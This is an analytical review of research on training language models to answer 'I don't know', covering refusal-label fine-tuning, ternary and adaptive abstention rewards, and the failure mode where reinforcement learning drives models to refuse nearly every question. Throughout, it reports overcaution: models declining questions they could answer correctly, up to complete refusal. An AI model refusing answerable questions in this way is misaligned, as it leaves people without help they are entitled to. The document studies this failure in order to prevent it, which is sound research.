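Labels from a different model are a more extreme mismatch. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on labels made with Mistral 7B or Baichuan2 7B, correct answers fell from 29% to 18% and 9% respectively, and needless abstentions rose from 19% of the test questions to 28% and 36%. This is some evidence that a model learns about its own knowledge and not just which questions look hard, because much the same questions would look hard to every model. But the borrowed training sets also contained more refusals, which would have increased abstention anyway.

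### Teaching answers that the model does not know

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to give the reference answer whether or not it already knew the fact. This may teach it to answer confidently when it doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea by varying the share of fine-tuning examples that contained new facts. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that matched what it already knew. Its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned the new facts.

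Yang and colleagues found a similar effect. They fine-tuned one model on reference answers for all 8,000 training questions, including the quarter or so whose answers it was unlikely to know. That model got only 88% right on 1,000 questions that the original model had answered correctly. The model trained with refusals in place of the unknown answers got 96%.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two later explanations. Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's responses to unknown questions imitate the targets paired with unknown questions in training. If those targets were specific facts, the model tends to invent one, and if they were refusals, it tends to refuse. Sun and colleagues found that learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts.

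These results favour refusal targets over R-Tuning's targets, which include answers the model doesn't know. The words "I am unsure" may limit the damage by marking those answers as doubtful. Since the harm grows as the model learns the new facts, the length of training should also matter. Zhang, Diao and colleagues trained for one pass through their data, while the 2026 rerun used four, which may have contributed to the rerun's weaker results.

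### Transfer to new subjects

A model can lower its training loss by learning which topics or phrasings usually come with "I don't know". It would then abstain well on similar questions and badly on others. Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested for this by training on half of the subject areas in ParaRel and testing on the other half. On the unfamiliar half, the 13-billion-parameter model trained with refusal targets chose to answer 30% of the questions. The original model had answered 69% of those correctly, compared with 34% of all questions in that half. Both percentages come from the original model, so the gap can't be due to better answers after fine-tuning, and it shows that the choice of what to answer transferred well. Transfer was weaker in the 3-billion-parameter model, where the corresponding figures were 47% and 30%.

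Models abstain less accurately on datasets other than the one they were trained on. The model trained with Yang and colleagues' last method, which uses a training example for each sample, declined 16% of the TriviaQA questions that the original model got right, but 24% of such questions in a subset of Natural Questions. Yang and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have known, so a model that had learned to recognise its own ignorance should have declined nearly all of them. The model trained with the last method declined 86%, while the one trained with the one-in-ten cut-off declined only 34%.

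Cheng and colleagues reported good transfer from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, using a score that adds correct answers to abstentions on unknown questions. Their fine-tuned model scored 70%, compared with 61% for a prompt alone. But 75% of the questions counted as unknown under their strict cut-off, so a program that always abstained would have scored 75%, more than any of their methods. The fine-tuned model also declined 98% of questions about invented entities, but the untrained model declined 92% of them when a prompt told it to abstain if it didn't know, which weakens this as evidence for the fine-tuning.

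### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses that a model already produces. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model, abstained on only 0.03% of competition mathematics questions, even when it was allowed to. At that rate, with eight sampled responses per question, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention to reward. After reinforcement learning, the model never abstained.

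Jha and colleagues then added a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning. One version replaced a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know". The other used R-Tuning's method to select questions the model couldn't answer, and set refusals as the target answers for those questions. Selective risk is calculated from the published shares.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
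|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 66% | 34% | 0% | 34% |
| After random refusals | 35% | 26% | 39% | 43% |
| After refusals on missed questions | 21% | 34% | 44% | 61% |

Both supervised versions abstained on some questions, but they became so much worse at mathematics that a larger share of the answers they did give was wrong. Neither is the best choice under any error penalty, because the model with no supervised stage scores highest up to a penalty of about 1.9 and always abstaining scores highest above that. Jha and colleagues blame the last version's poor result on too many refusals, since it abstained on about 60% of questions after the supervised stage, and they suggest keeping refusals to 20–30% of the examples. The comparison is rough because the test sets had only about 100 questions and the abstention reward differed between the runs with and without a supervised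 stage.

The supervised stage was unnecessary on medical multiple-choice questions, where "I don't know" was one of the options. The same model already chose it 6.6% of the time, and reinforcement learning alone could raise that share. For open-ended questions, *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses both stages, starting with supervised examples of reasoning that ends in abstention. The resulting model was one of the three in *DeclineCraft* that became more cautious but also declined questions other models answered correctly.

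## Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

Fine-tuning labels become outdated as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because a grader scores the model's new responses throughout training. Whether the model learns to abstain then depends on the reward for "I don't know".

The simplest reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, can only discourage abstention. If none of the sampled responses to a question is correct, every advantage is zero. If at least one is correct, the group's mean reward is above zero, so every abstention has a negative advantage and becomes less likely. Wrong answers have the same negative advantage, but an update that makes correct answers more likely also tends to make the model attempt more questions, including ones it gets wrong, so attempts gradually replace abstentions. In *KARL* (2026), training with this reward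 on Natural Questions raised accuracy but eliminated abstention.

### The ternary reward

Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019), in *Learning When Not to Answer*, proposed a ternary reward for systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. In a common version for language models, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns r, a number between −1 and 1. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Answering is therefore better than abstaining when 2p − 1 > r, or

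p > (1 + r)/2

Subtracting r from all three rewards and rescaling them so that a correct answer earns 1 gives an equivalent error penalty of (1 + r)/(1 − r).

| Reward for abstaining, r | Correctness threshold | Equivalent error penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0.33 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 0.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 3 |

Abstaining still scores higher than a wrong answer when r is negative, as long as r is above −1. *TIAR* (2026), which proposes a reward that varies with a question's difficulty, notes that r = 0 fixes the threshold at 50% for every question.

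The training update uses only the advantages of the sampled responses, not p itself. Suppose that two of eight responses to a question are correct, three are wrong and three abstain. With r = 0, the mean reward is (2 − 3)/8 = −0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.78, so an abstention has an advantage of 0.125/0.78 = 0.16. The table compares four rewards.

| Reward | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong |
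|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Ternary, r = −0.25 | 1.57 | −0.04 | −1.01 |
| Ternary, r = 0 | 1.44 | 0.16 | −1.12 |
| Ternary, r = 0.3 | 1.25 | 0.39 | −1.22 |

Abstaining has a positive advantage exactly when the share of correct answers among the attempts is below (1 + r)/2. Here two of the five attempts (40%) are correct, which is above the threshold for r = −0.25 and below the thresholds for the other two values of r. The share of correct attempts in the group thus serves as a rough estimate of p.

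The value of r affects the sign of the advantages more reliably than their size. If five responses are wrong and three abstain, abstentions have an advantage of 1.29 and wrong answers −0.77 for any r above −1, because the standard deviation is proportional to the gap between the two rewards. *EchoSpec* (2026) proves this for groups of any size and for any error penalty. With a penalty of only 0.1, which should make a model answer whenever it is more than 9% sure, the search agents in that study abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. According to *KARL*, groups with only wrong and abstaining responses have the most influence on what a model learns about abstention.

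In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) did not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so moves the threshold. In one test, they trained a small model that initially got 70% of its answers right on school mathematics, and varied the reward for a correct answer relative to the reward for abstaining. When answering initially had the higher expected reward, no run ended with the model abstaining on most problems, so the threshold predicted the overall direction of training well.

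### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the ternary reward with r = 0. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages, then tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Questions in the last two sets require combining several facts. The models answered either from memory or with retrieved documents, which were up to 50 web pages per question for CRAG and Wikipedia text for the others. The prompt allowed "I don't know", and a larger model judged the answers against reference answers.

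The table shows averages over the four datasets before and after training. The figures come from the revised paper that Wei and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, except for the last two columns, which are calculated from the others.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, from memory | 32.1% → 31.0% | 53.1% → 20.5% | 14.8% → 48.5% | 62% → 40% |
| Llama, with retrieval | 37.7% → 44.4% | 54.1% → 18.8% | 8.2% → 36.8% | 59% → 30% |
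| Qwen, from memory | 22.7% → 18.6% | 61.4% → 12.9% | 15.9% → 68.5% | 73% → 41% |
| Qwen, with retrieval | 38.6% → 37.6% | 46.5% → 14.6% | 14.9% → 47.8% | 55% → 28% |

Wei and colleagues also trained versions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Using 1 and 0 instead would give the same normalised advantages. With this reward, Llama with retrieval answered almost every question, getting 52% right and 48% wrong. With the ternary reward, it gave 8 fewer correct answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is a worthwhile trade if the error penalty is above about 0.27.

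The other baselines were supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, reinforcement learning from human preferences, and three methods designed to teach models the limits of their knowledge, including R-Tuning. Wei and colleagues ranked them by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the score under an error penalty of 1. TruthRL came first in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, dataset and retrieval. R-Tuning won the other two by abstaining on 76% and 96% of the questions. On MuSiQue, TruthRL scored below zero in all four combinations, so it did worse than a model that always abstains, which would score zero.

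The R-Tuning baseline might have been more competitive with a stricter cut-off for counting a question as known. It labelled a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, so a question that the model got right once in 370 attempts on average had an even chance of counting as known.

Other variations tested parts of the method, using Llama with retrieval except where another model is named:

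- **Adding labels.** Wei and colleagues gave a bonus for abstaining on questions that the original model had always got wrong. This cut wrong answers from 48% to 38% under the reward that treated abstentions as wrong, but lowered the score slightly under the ternary reward. They suggest that the labels had become outdated as the model learned.
- **Training on preference pairs.** Training once on fixed pairs of better and worse responses left 51% of answers wrong on average. Repeating this with fresh pairs reduced the figure to 32% in the third round, but it rose to 43% in the fourth. TruthRL reached 19%.
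- **Changing the grader.** With a rule-based grader instead of a language model, the trained model abstained on 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. Rules can reject a correct answer because of its wording, which would make every attempt look like a bad bet.
- **Larger models.** Wrong answers on CRAG fell from 27% to 18% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a smaller drop than in the 3-billion-parameter models, which started at about 45%.

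### Better answers or fewer answers

Training can reduce wrong answers by making the model answer correctly more often or abstain more often. For Llama with retrieval, wrong answers fell by 35 percentage points, while correct answers rose by 7 and abstentions by 29. In the other three rows of the table, correct answers fell slightly, so the net reduction in wrong answers came entirely from abstaining.

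On CRAG's comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, most of the improvement came instead from better answers. Wrong answers fell from 40% to 17%, while correct answers rose from 50% to 69% and abstentions only from 11% to 15%. However, the set appears to have only about 100 questions, judging by the percentages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the models had not been trained, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, while correct answers and abstentions both rose, by similar amounts.

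These totals can hide offsetting changes, since a model might learn 10 new answers while declining 10 questions it used to get right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues reran TruthRL on three models and three sets of factual questions, without retrieval, and compared the answers to each question before and after training. On average, the original model had answered 84% of the abstained questions wrongly. Among the questions the trained model did answer, the share answered correctly rose by about 5 percentage points. The trained model answered 56% of all questions on average. Combining these averages suggests that, per 100 questions, abstaining removed about 37 wrong answers and 7 correct ones, while better answering produced a net gain of only about 3 correct answers.

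Abstention therefore accounted for most of the improvement, but TruthRL was no better at choosing when to abstain than a filter that withheld the original model's answers when several samples differed in meaning. At the same coverage, 85% of the answers the filter withheld were wrong, compared with 84% for TruthRL. TruthRL still had a lower selective risk (27% compared with 31%) because it was better at answering the questions.

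### Changing the reward for abstaining

Wei and colleagues also varied r for Llama on CRAG with retrieval. The last three columns below, calculated from their results, show the score per 100 questions under the penalty that corresponds to each value of r.

| r | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, λ = 0.33 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 49 | 31 | −23 |
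| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 50 | 37 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 45 | 35 | 3 |

They concluded that r = 0 gave the best balance, but they scored the models with an error penalty of 1, the penalty that r = 0 corresponds to. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, r = 0.5 is better. At a penalty of 0.33, r = −0.5 should have scored highest but fell short by only about a point.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that r had much less influence. Across the same three values, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of their nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, lowering r from 0.5 to −0.5 unexpectedly reduced coverage from 46% to 38%, whereas Wei and colleagues found that the same change raised it from 66% to 85%. Dividing by the standard deviation could explain why r had so little influence, because it removes the effect of r in groups without a correct answer.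 Such groups are probably more common when models answer from memory, as they did in the reruns.

Jha and colleagues varied r on medical multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. They trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B without a supervised stage. The table gives the percentages of correct, wrong and abstaining responses. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding or invalid responses.

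| | Granite: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| r = −0.5 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| r = −0.25 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| r = 0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| r = 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

For Granite, r = −0.25 changed little, while r = 0 removed most of the wrong answers and two thirds of the correct ones. For Qwen, only r = 0.3 clearly reduced wrong answers, by 17 percentage points, and it reduced correct answers by as much. Every large reduction in wrong answers therefore came from answering less. With only about 100 test questions, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

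The table doesn't support Jha and colleagues' conclusion that abstention rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 consistently reduce wrong answers without severely harming accuracy. The disagreement is partly about the starting point. Qwen got 32.5% wrong without an "I don't know" option, so some of the improvement they report came just from adding the option.

The thresholds help explain why the two models reacted so differently. Granite got about 47% of the questions right when it had to answer. If it could not tell which ones it would get right, it should switch from answering everything to answering nothing when the threshold passes 47%, at about r = −0.06. Its abstention rate did jump from 7% at r = −0.25 to 78% at r = 0. Qwen got 67.5% right, so the same switch would come only at about r = 0.35. Qwen was also somewhat selective, since its selective risk fell from 29% before training to 18%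 at r = 0.3.

### Open-ended questions

On open-ended competition mathematics, Granite almost never abstained, so the ternary reward worked like an ordinary reward for correct answers. With r = −0.25 and no supervised stage, correct answers rose from 46% to 66% and wrong ones fell from 54% to 34%, entirely because Granite got better at mathematics.

After a supervised stage with refusals on missed questions, r did affect Granite's behaviour in mathematics. Raising r from −0.95 to −0.25 increased abstention from 5% to 81% and cut wrong answers from 69% to 10%. Correct answers also fell, from 25% to 9%, and more than half of the remaining answers were still wrong. Some abstentions were sensible. After the other supervised stage, with random refusals, the model reached 3/8 on a problem whose correct answer was 1/2, then expressed doubt about its reasoning and declined to answer.

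Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, had more success with open-ended mathematics. They set the error penalty λ directly in the reward and trained Qwen3.5 4B on harder problems from MATH, which Jha and colleagues also used. They tested it on 2,538 problems, with 16 responses to each. With no penalty, about 89% of responses were correct and 11.4% were wrong. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.25% and left 87.6% correct. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but abstentions rose to 34% and only about 63% of responses were correct. The drop in wrong answers came from abstaining, since correct answers fell as well.

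Several differences could explain why abstention training worked here but not for Granite. The model was newer than Granite, much better at mathematics, and had already had a short warm-up with reinforcement learning. The penalties were also higher, since r = −0.25 is equivalent to a penalty of 0.6.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3 1.7B on Knights & Knaves, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. For these they used a training method that does not divide by the standard deviation. With a penalty of 1, the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its error rate fell from about 15% to below 2%. Correct answers fell from 84% to 78%, so the model again made fewer errors because it answered less often.

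For a given penalty, the best-scoring model was generally one trained with a similar penalty. The model trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points per puzzle when mistakes carried no penalty and −2.36 when each lost 20 points, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 still averaged 0.56 when each mistake lost 20 points. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to replace these models with a single model whose prompt stated the penalty. That model became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it did not match the separately trained models.

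High penalties also made training less stable. With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% early in training before falling back to 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

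## Why abstention rewards can teach a model to refuse everything

Abstention training sometimes leads a model to refuse every question, even though it could usually score higher by answering the ones it can reliably get right. This happened on Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzles at a penalty of 20.

*KARL* traces the problem to groups of responses that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups reinforce abstaining whenever it earns more than a wrong answer, so later groups contain fewer attempts and are less likely to include a correct answer. If a model gets a question right on 30% of attempts, eight attempts will include at least one correct answer 94% of the time, but two attempts will do so only 51% of the time. As more groups lack a correct answer, abstaining is reinforced more often. Once all eight responses are abstentions, the model learns nothing more from the question.

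The training curves in *KARL* show this happening to Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. With the ternary reward and r = 0, the share of correct answers fell early in training at all three batch sizes (64, 128 and 256). With a batch size of 64, the model quickly reached 100% abstention and stopped learning. That run may have done worst because smaller batches give noisier updates, and more of them from the same data. The ternary run in the paper's main results still answered 46% of the questions, so the ternary reward does not always lead to complete refusal.

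This explains why a model stops answering questions that it mostly gets wrong. But on easy questions, most attempts are correct and abstentions have negative advantages, so something else must make the model abstain.

### How pressure from hard questions spreads

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation. They write the chance that a model answers a question as a logistic function of a score v:

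chance of answering = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

A score of 2 gives an 88% chance, 0 gives 50% and −5 gives 0.7%. Training works by changing v, and the effect of a small change depends on the slope of this curve, which equals the chance of answering times the chance of abstaining. The slope is 0.25 at a score of 0 but only 0.007 at −5. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the reward pushes v by

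slope × [p − λ(1 − p)]

The expression in brackets is the expected score for answering. When the model almost never answers, the slope is close to zero, so even a question it would certainly get right has little effect on the update.

Many training methods include a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Developers rely on it to prevent drastic changes. But it acts on v through the same slope. If v₀ is the starting score and β is the strength of the penalty, the total push is

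slope × [p − λ(1 − p) − β(v − v₀)]

The pull back towards v₀ is proportional to the distance from v₀ times the slope. The slope shrinks exponentially as the distance grows, so the pull fades as the model approaches complete refusal. The penalty for refusing everything is also small. For a model that starts out answering 88% of the time, complete refusal has a KL divergence of about 2.1, which subtracts 0.002 points per question at a typical β of 0.001. A less common form of the penalty, which measures the divergence in the opposite direction, would keep the model answering occasionally.

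A language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so their scores don't change independently. If they did, the problem wouldn't matter much, because the scores of hard questions would fall, those of easy questions would rise, and for a small β the model would end up close to Chow's rule. Che and colleagues treat v as the sum of a constant shared by all questions and a term for the individual question. The range of the individual terms widens only slowly during the collapse. Hard questions push the shared constant down and easy ones push it up.

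Suppose λ is 4.5, which gives a threshold of 82%, and the model would get 25% of the hard questions and 95% of the easy ones right. Answering a hard question scores −3.1 on average, and answering an easy one scores +0.7. If 80% of the questions are hard and the slopes are equal, the downward pressure from the hard questions is about 17 times the upward pressure from the easy ones, so the constant falls and the model stops answering both kinds.

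The average training reward meanwhile rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer who watches only that curve would see steady improvement. The model can eventually recover, because the few questions it still answers are increasingly the easy ones, but recovery can take far longer than an ordinary training run.

In this analysis, collapse has three necessary conditions:

- Answering every question must lose points on average, which means that average accuracy is below the correctness threshold.
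- The questions must share parameters that can separate easy from hard ones only to a limited degree.
- Abstaining must be a discrete choice that the model makes during training.

Che and colleagues illustrated the first condition with a simulation in which the model was right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% on the other half. At a penalty of 4.5, the model answered no questions after 10,000 steps, even when it had a signal good enough to answer 47% of them for a higher average reward than abstaining. At a penalty of 1, its average accuracy of 55% was above the threshold, and the model did not collapse.

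Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments partly fit this pattern. On their logic puzzles, the model was 84% accurate, below the thresholds of 91% and 95% for penalties of 10 and 20. These were the two penalties at which abstention spread to almost all the easier puzzles, at least for a time. But on competition mathematics, the model was 89% accurate, also below the 91% threshold, and it still answered most problems. So low average accuracy makes collapse possible but doesn't guarantee it.

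### How group normalisation erases the penalty

Dividing by the standard deviation creates a separate problem. Suppose one of eight responses gives an answer and the other seven abstain. If the answer earns R and abstaining earns 0, the mean reward is R/8 and the standard deviation is |R|√7/8. The answer's advantage is therefore

A = (R − R/8) / (|R|√7/8) = ±√7 ≈ ±2.6

The answer's advantage is positive if the answer is correct and negative if it is wrong. The size of R cancels out, so a wrong answer has the same advantage whether it loses 1 point or 9. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the average push towards answering is (2p − 1)√7, which is positive when p is above 1/2. The model therefore learns to answer when p is above 50%, whatever penalty the developer chose. Setting r instead of λ doesn't avoid this, because normalised advantages stay the same when all the rewards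 shift or scale together.

The penalty has more influence when a group contains several answers. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and the penalty is 4.5, it should always abstain, because the threshold for answering is 82%. When four of eight responses are answers, their advantages sum to −0.72 on average, which discourages answering. With two answers the sum is −0.11, and with only one it is +0.53. Training therefore discourages answering when answers are common but encourages it when they are rare, so the model settles at one or two answers in eight. Che and colleagues show that group size largely determines this rate.

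For penalties below 1, the model instead abstains too often. With r = −0.5, the threshold should be 25%, but once answers become rare, the model learns to abstain on questions it would get right 40% of the time. This may have contributed to the heavy abstention that *EchoSpec* found at a penalty of 0.1.

Che and colleagues checked the effect on real questions by freezing a Qwen2.5 model and training only a four-parameter function that decided whether to answer. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 all produced the same push. They also show mathematically that discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones, a common way to avoid wasted updates, does not help, because the expected push from the reward per generated response stays the same.

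### Collapse in a language model

Che and colleagues then trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Of the training questions, 80% were ones the model got right 15–35% of the time, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The penalty was 4.5. Every response had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering. Their training method did not divide by the standard deviation, so this normalisation can't have caused the results.

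The model was tested on 500 easy questions that it had not seen in training. Its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model still knew most of the answers, since it got 94–97% right when made to respond.

In paired control runs, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty and the random draws. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. As predicted, the reward gradient was zero after the collapse and the gradient of the KL penalty on the choice to answer was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the control run had a reward gradient of 108.

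A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version began differently, because that model already declined about half the questions it could answer when given the option. It still collapsed by step 10 and stayed near a probability of 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900 it recovered to a median of 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so it was still refusing many questions it could answer. In its control run, the median reached 0.93 within ten steps. The smaller model did not recover in 8,000 steps.

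### Why TruthRL did not collapse

TruthRL used a ternary reward and group normalisation, but the model did not learn to refuse everything. Che and colleagues give two reasons. With an abstention reward of r = 0, TruthRL's threshold for answering was already 50%, so normalisation left it unchanged. They also argue that curated training questions, or questions that come with retrieved documents, may be easy enough that a model gains points on average by answering all of them.

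The second reason is less convincing for the runs without retrieval. Before training, Llama got 38% of its attempts right from memory, averaged over the four test sets, yet it answered about half the questions after training. TruthRL trained only on CRAG, where accuracy may have been higher, but the results in *KARL* raise the same doubt. Its Llama model initially got 41% of its attempts right on Natural Questions, which it was also trained on, and only some of the *KARL* runs collapsed. Perhaps these models could separate easy from hard questions better than the analysis assumes. In the simulations, a model whose score could vary without limit recovered much sooner.

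The experiments also don't show how far the result applies to ordinary training. Che and colleagues tested only a forced choice at the first token, whereas models normally refuse in their own words, sometimes halfway through a response. Both of their models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and they built the training mixtures to meet the condition for collapse. The experiments used standard language models, in which answers and refusals share parameters, but the proof doesn't cover such models.

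Che and colleagues recommend training the model to report its confidence instead of choosing whether to abstain. Three other methods keep the choice but vary the abstention reward from question to question.

### KARL

KARL's reward depends on whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one of its eight responses is correct, correct responses earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions both lose 1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers lose 1.

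In groups with no correct answer, KARL's reward produces the same normalised advantages as TruthRL's, so it doesn't change training on the groups to which *KARL* attributes the collapse. The two rewards differ only in groups with a correct answer, where KARL's makes abstaining as bad as being wrong. If j of the eight responses are correct, each abstention has an advantage of −√(j/(8 − j)). If none is correct and k are wrong, the advantage is +√(k/(8 − k)). Averaging over the possible outcomes gives the accuracy above which training favours answering. This threshold is about 22% if seven of the eight responses attempt the question, 25% if four do and 50% if only one does. With TruthRL's reward it is always 50%. KARL's reward therefore encourages more answering at first, but this effect disappears once attempts become rare.

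Its two-stage schedule deals with the problem groups more directly. In the first half of training, half the questions use the plain reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. With that reward, groups without a correct answer have no effect. In the second half, all questions use the new reward. The table gives the results on Natural Questions, with scores per 100 questions calculated from the published percentages.

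| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama, ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, ternary reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

Models trained with KARL gave more correct answers than those trained with the ternary reward, but also more wrong ones. KARL scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 1.5 for Llama and 0.75 for Qwen. *KARL* ranks it first for both models, using a measure that gives more credit for answering. The case for KARL is stronger on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions the models had not trained on. Llama's correct answers rose from 39.0% with the ternary reward to 57.7% with KARL, while its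 wrong answers rose only from 4.0% to 9.5%.

Without the first stage, Llama got 36.0% right on Natural Questions and abstained on 50.0%, close to the result for the ternary reward. Using only the plain reward in the first stage was also worse, because the model stopped abstaining and the second stage then had no abstentions to reinforce. Group size also matters, because a model that gets a question right 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts but only 34% in four. With groups of four, Llama abstained on 57% of the questions and got 32% right.

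### TIAR

*TIAR* bases the reward for abstaining on p, the share of the group's attempts that are correct. Abstaining avoids the average outcome of an attempt, 2p − 1, so the reward is the negative of that, 1 − 2p. The reward is 1 if every attempt is wrong, 0 if half are correct and −1 if all are correct.

The threshold stays at 1/2, because 2p − 1 exceeds 1 − 2p exactly when p is above 1/2. But the gap between answering and abstaining doubles, which strengthens the push. Using 1 − 2p directly as the reward also raises the group's mean on hard questions, which lowers the advantage of the rare correct answers. In the earlier example with two correct answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions, the advantage of a correct answer would fall from 1.44 to 1.32.

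TIAR avoids this by calculating advantages with the ordinary ternary reward and then adding 1 − 2p to those of the abstentions. In the same example, the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.16 to 0.36. With five wrong answers and three abstentions, it rises from 1.29 to 2.29. TIAR therefore strengthens abstention most in the groups that can start a collapse, though it also discourages abstention more on easy questions. Its training runs did not collapse, but they lasted only 20 steps, which makes them a weak test.

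The measured benefit is small. On AbstentionBench, TIAR had a higher *abstention F1* than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets. This score combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. A fair coin would land heads at least 17 times in 31 tosses about 36% of the time. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% compared with 72.7%. All results came from single runs, and changing the size of the adjustment had an erratic effect. On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, accuracy was 54% with no adjustment, 37% at a strength of 0.3 and 56% at 0.5.

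### AWA-RL

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied search agents, which are models that can query a search engine several times before answering. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to search Wikipedia to answer questions that require combining several facts. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention r, so answering should be better than abstaining whenever the probability of being correct, p, is above r.

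A fixed abstention reward of only 0.05 made the agent refuse 99.9% of questions, although it should have answered whenever it was more than 5% sure. This happened even though the researchers had removed training questions that a preliminary run always got wrong. Group normalisation can explain the collapse, because it makes the size of the abstention reward irrelevant in groups with no correct answer. The researchers used no KL penalty, so a weak one can't be the cause. Fine-tuning the model on successful searches before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse, perhaps because more groups then contained a correct answer.

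Their method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), first measures how often a model trained without abstention gets each question right. If that share is p, the basic reward for abstaining is

r = 1 − p^γ

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1, and the method treats any p below 5% as 5%. If the agent's accuracy is still p, answering is better when p > 1 − p^γ. The threshold is 50% for γ = 1 and about 25% for γ = 0.2. Zhang, Fan and colleagues describe the balance as if an attempt earned p^γ, which would put the second threshold at 3%, but an attempt earns only p on average.

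AWA-RL also lowers r when the agent refuses more often across a batch than the measured accuracies predict, and raises it when the agent refuses less often. This correction can stop the feedback that leads to collapse. For example, if γ is 0.2 and the expected refusal rate is 30%, then once the actual rate passes about 52%, abstaining on the hardest questions earns less than zero, and so less than a wrong answer. Abstentions then have negative advantages even in groups with no correct answer, which does not happen with KARL's reward or TIAR.

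The table shows averages over three test sets, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two columns.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With fine-tuning first** | | | |
| r = 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| r = 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| **Without fine-tuning** | | | |
| r = 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| r = 0.05 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
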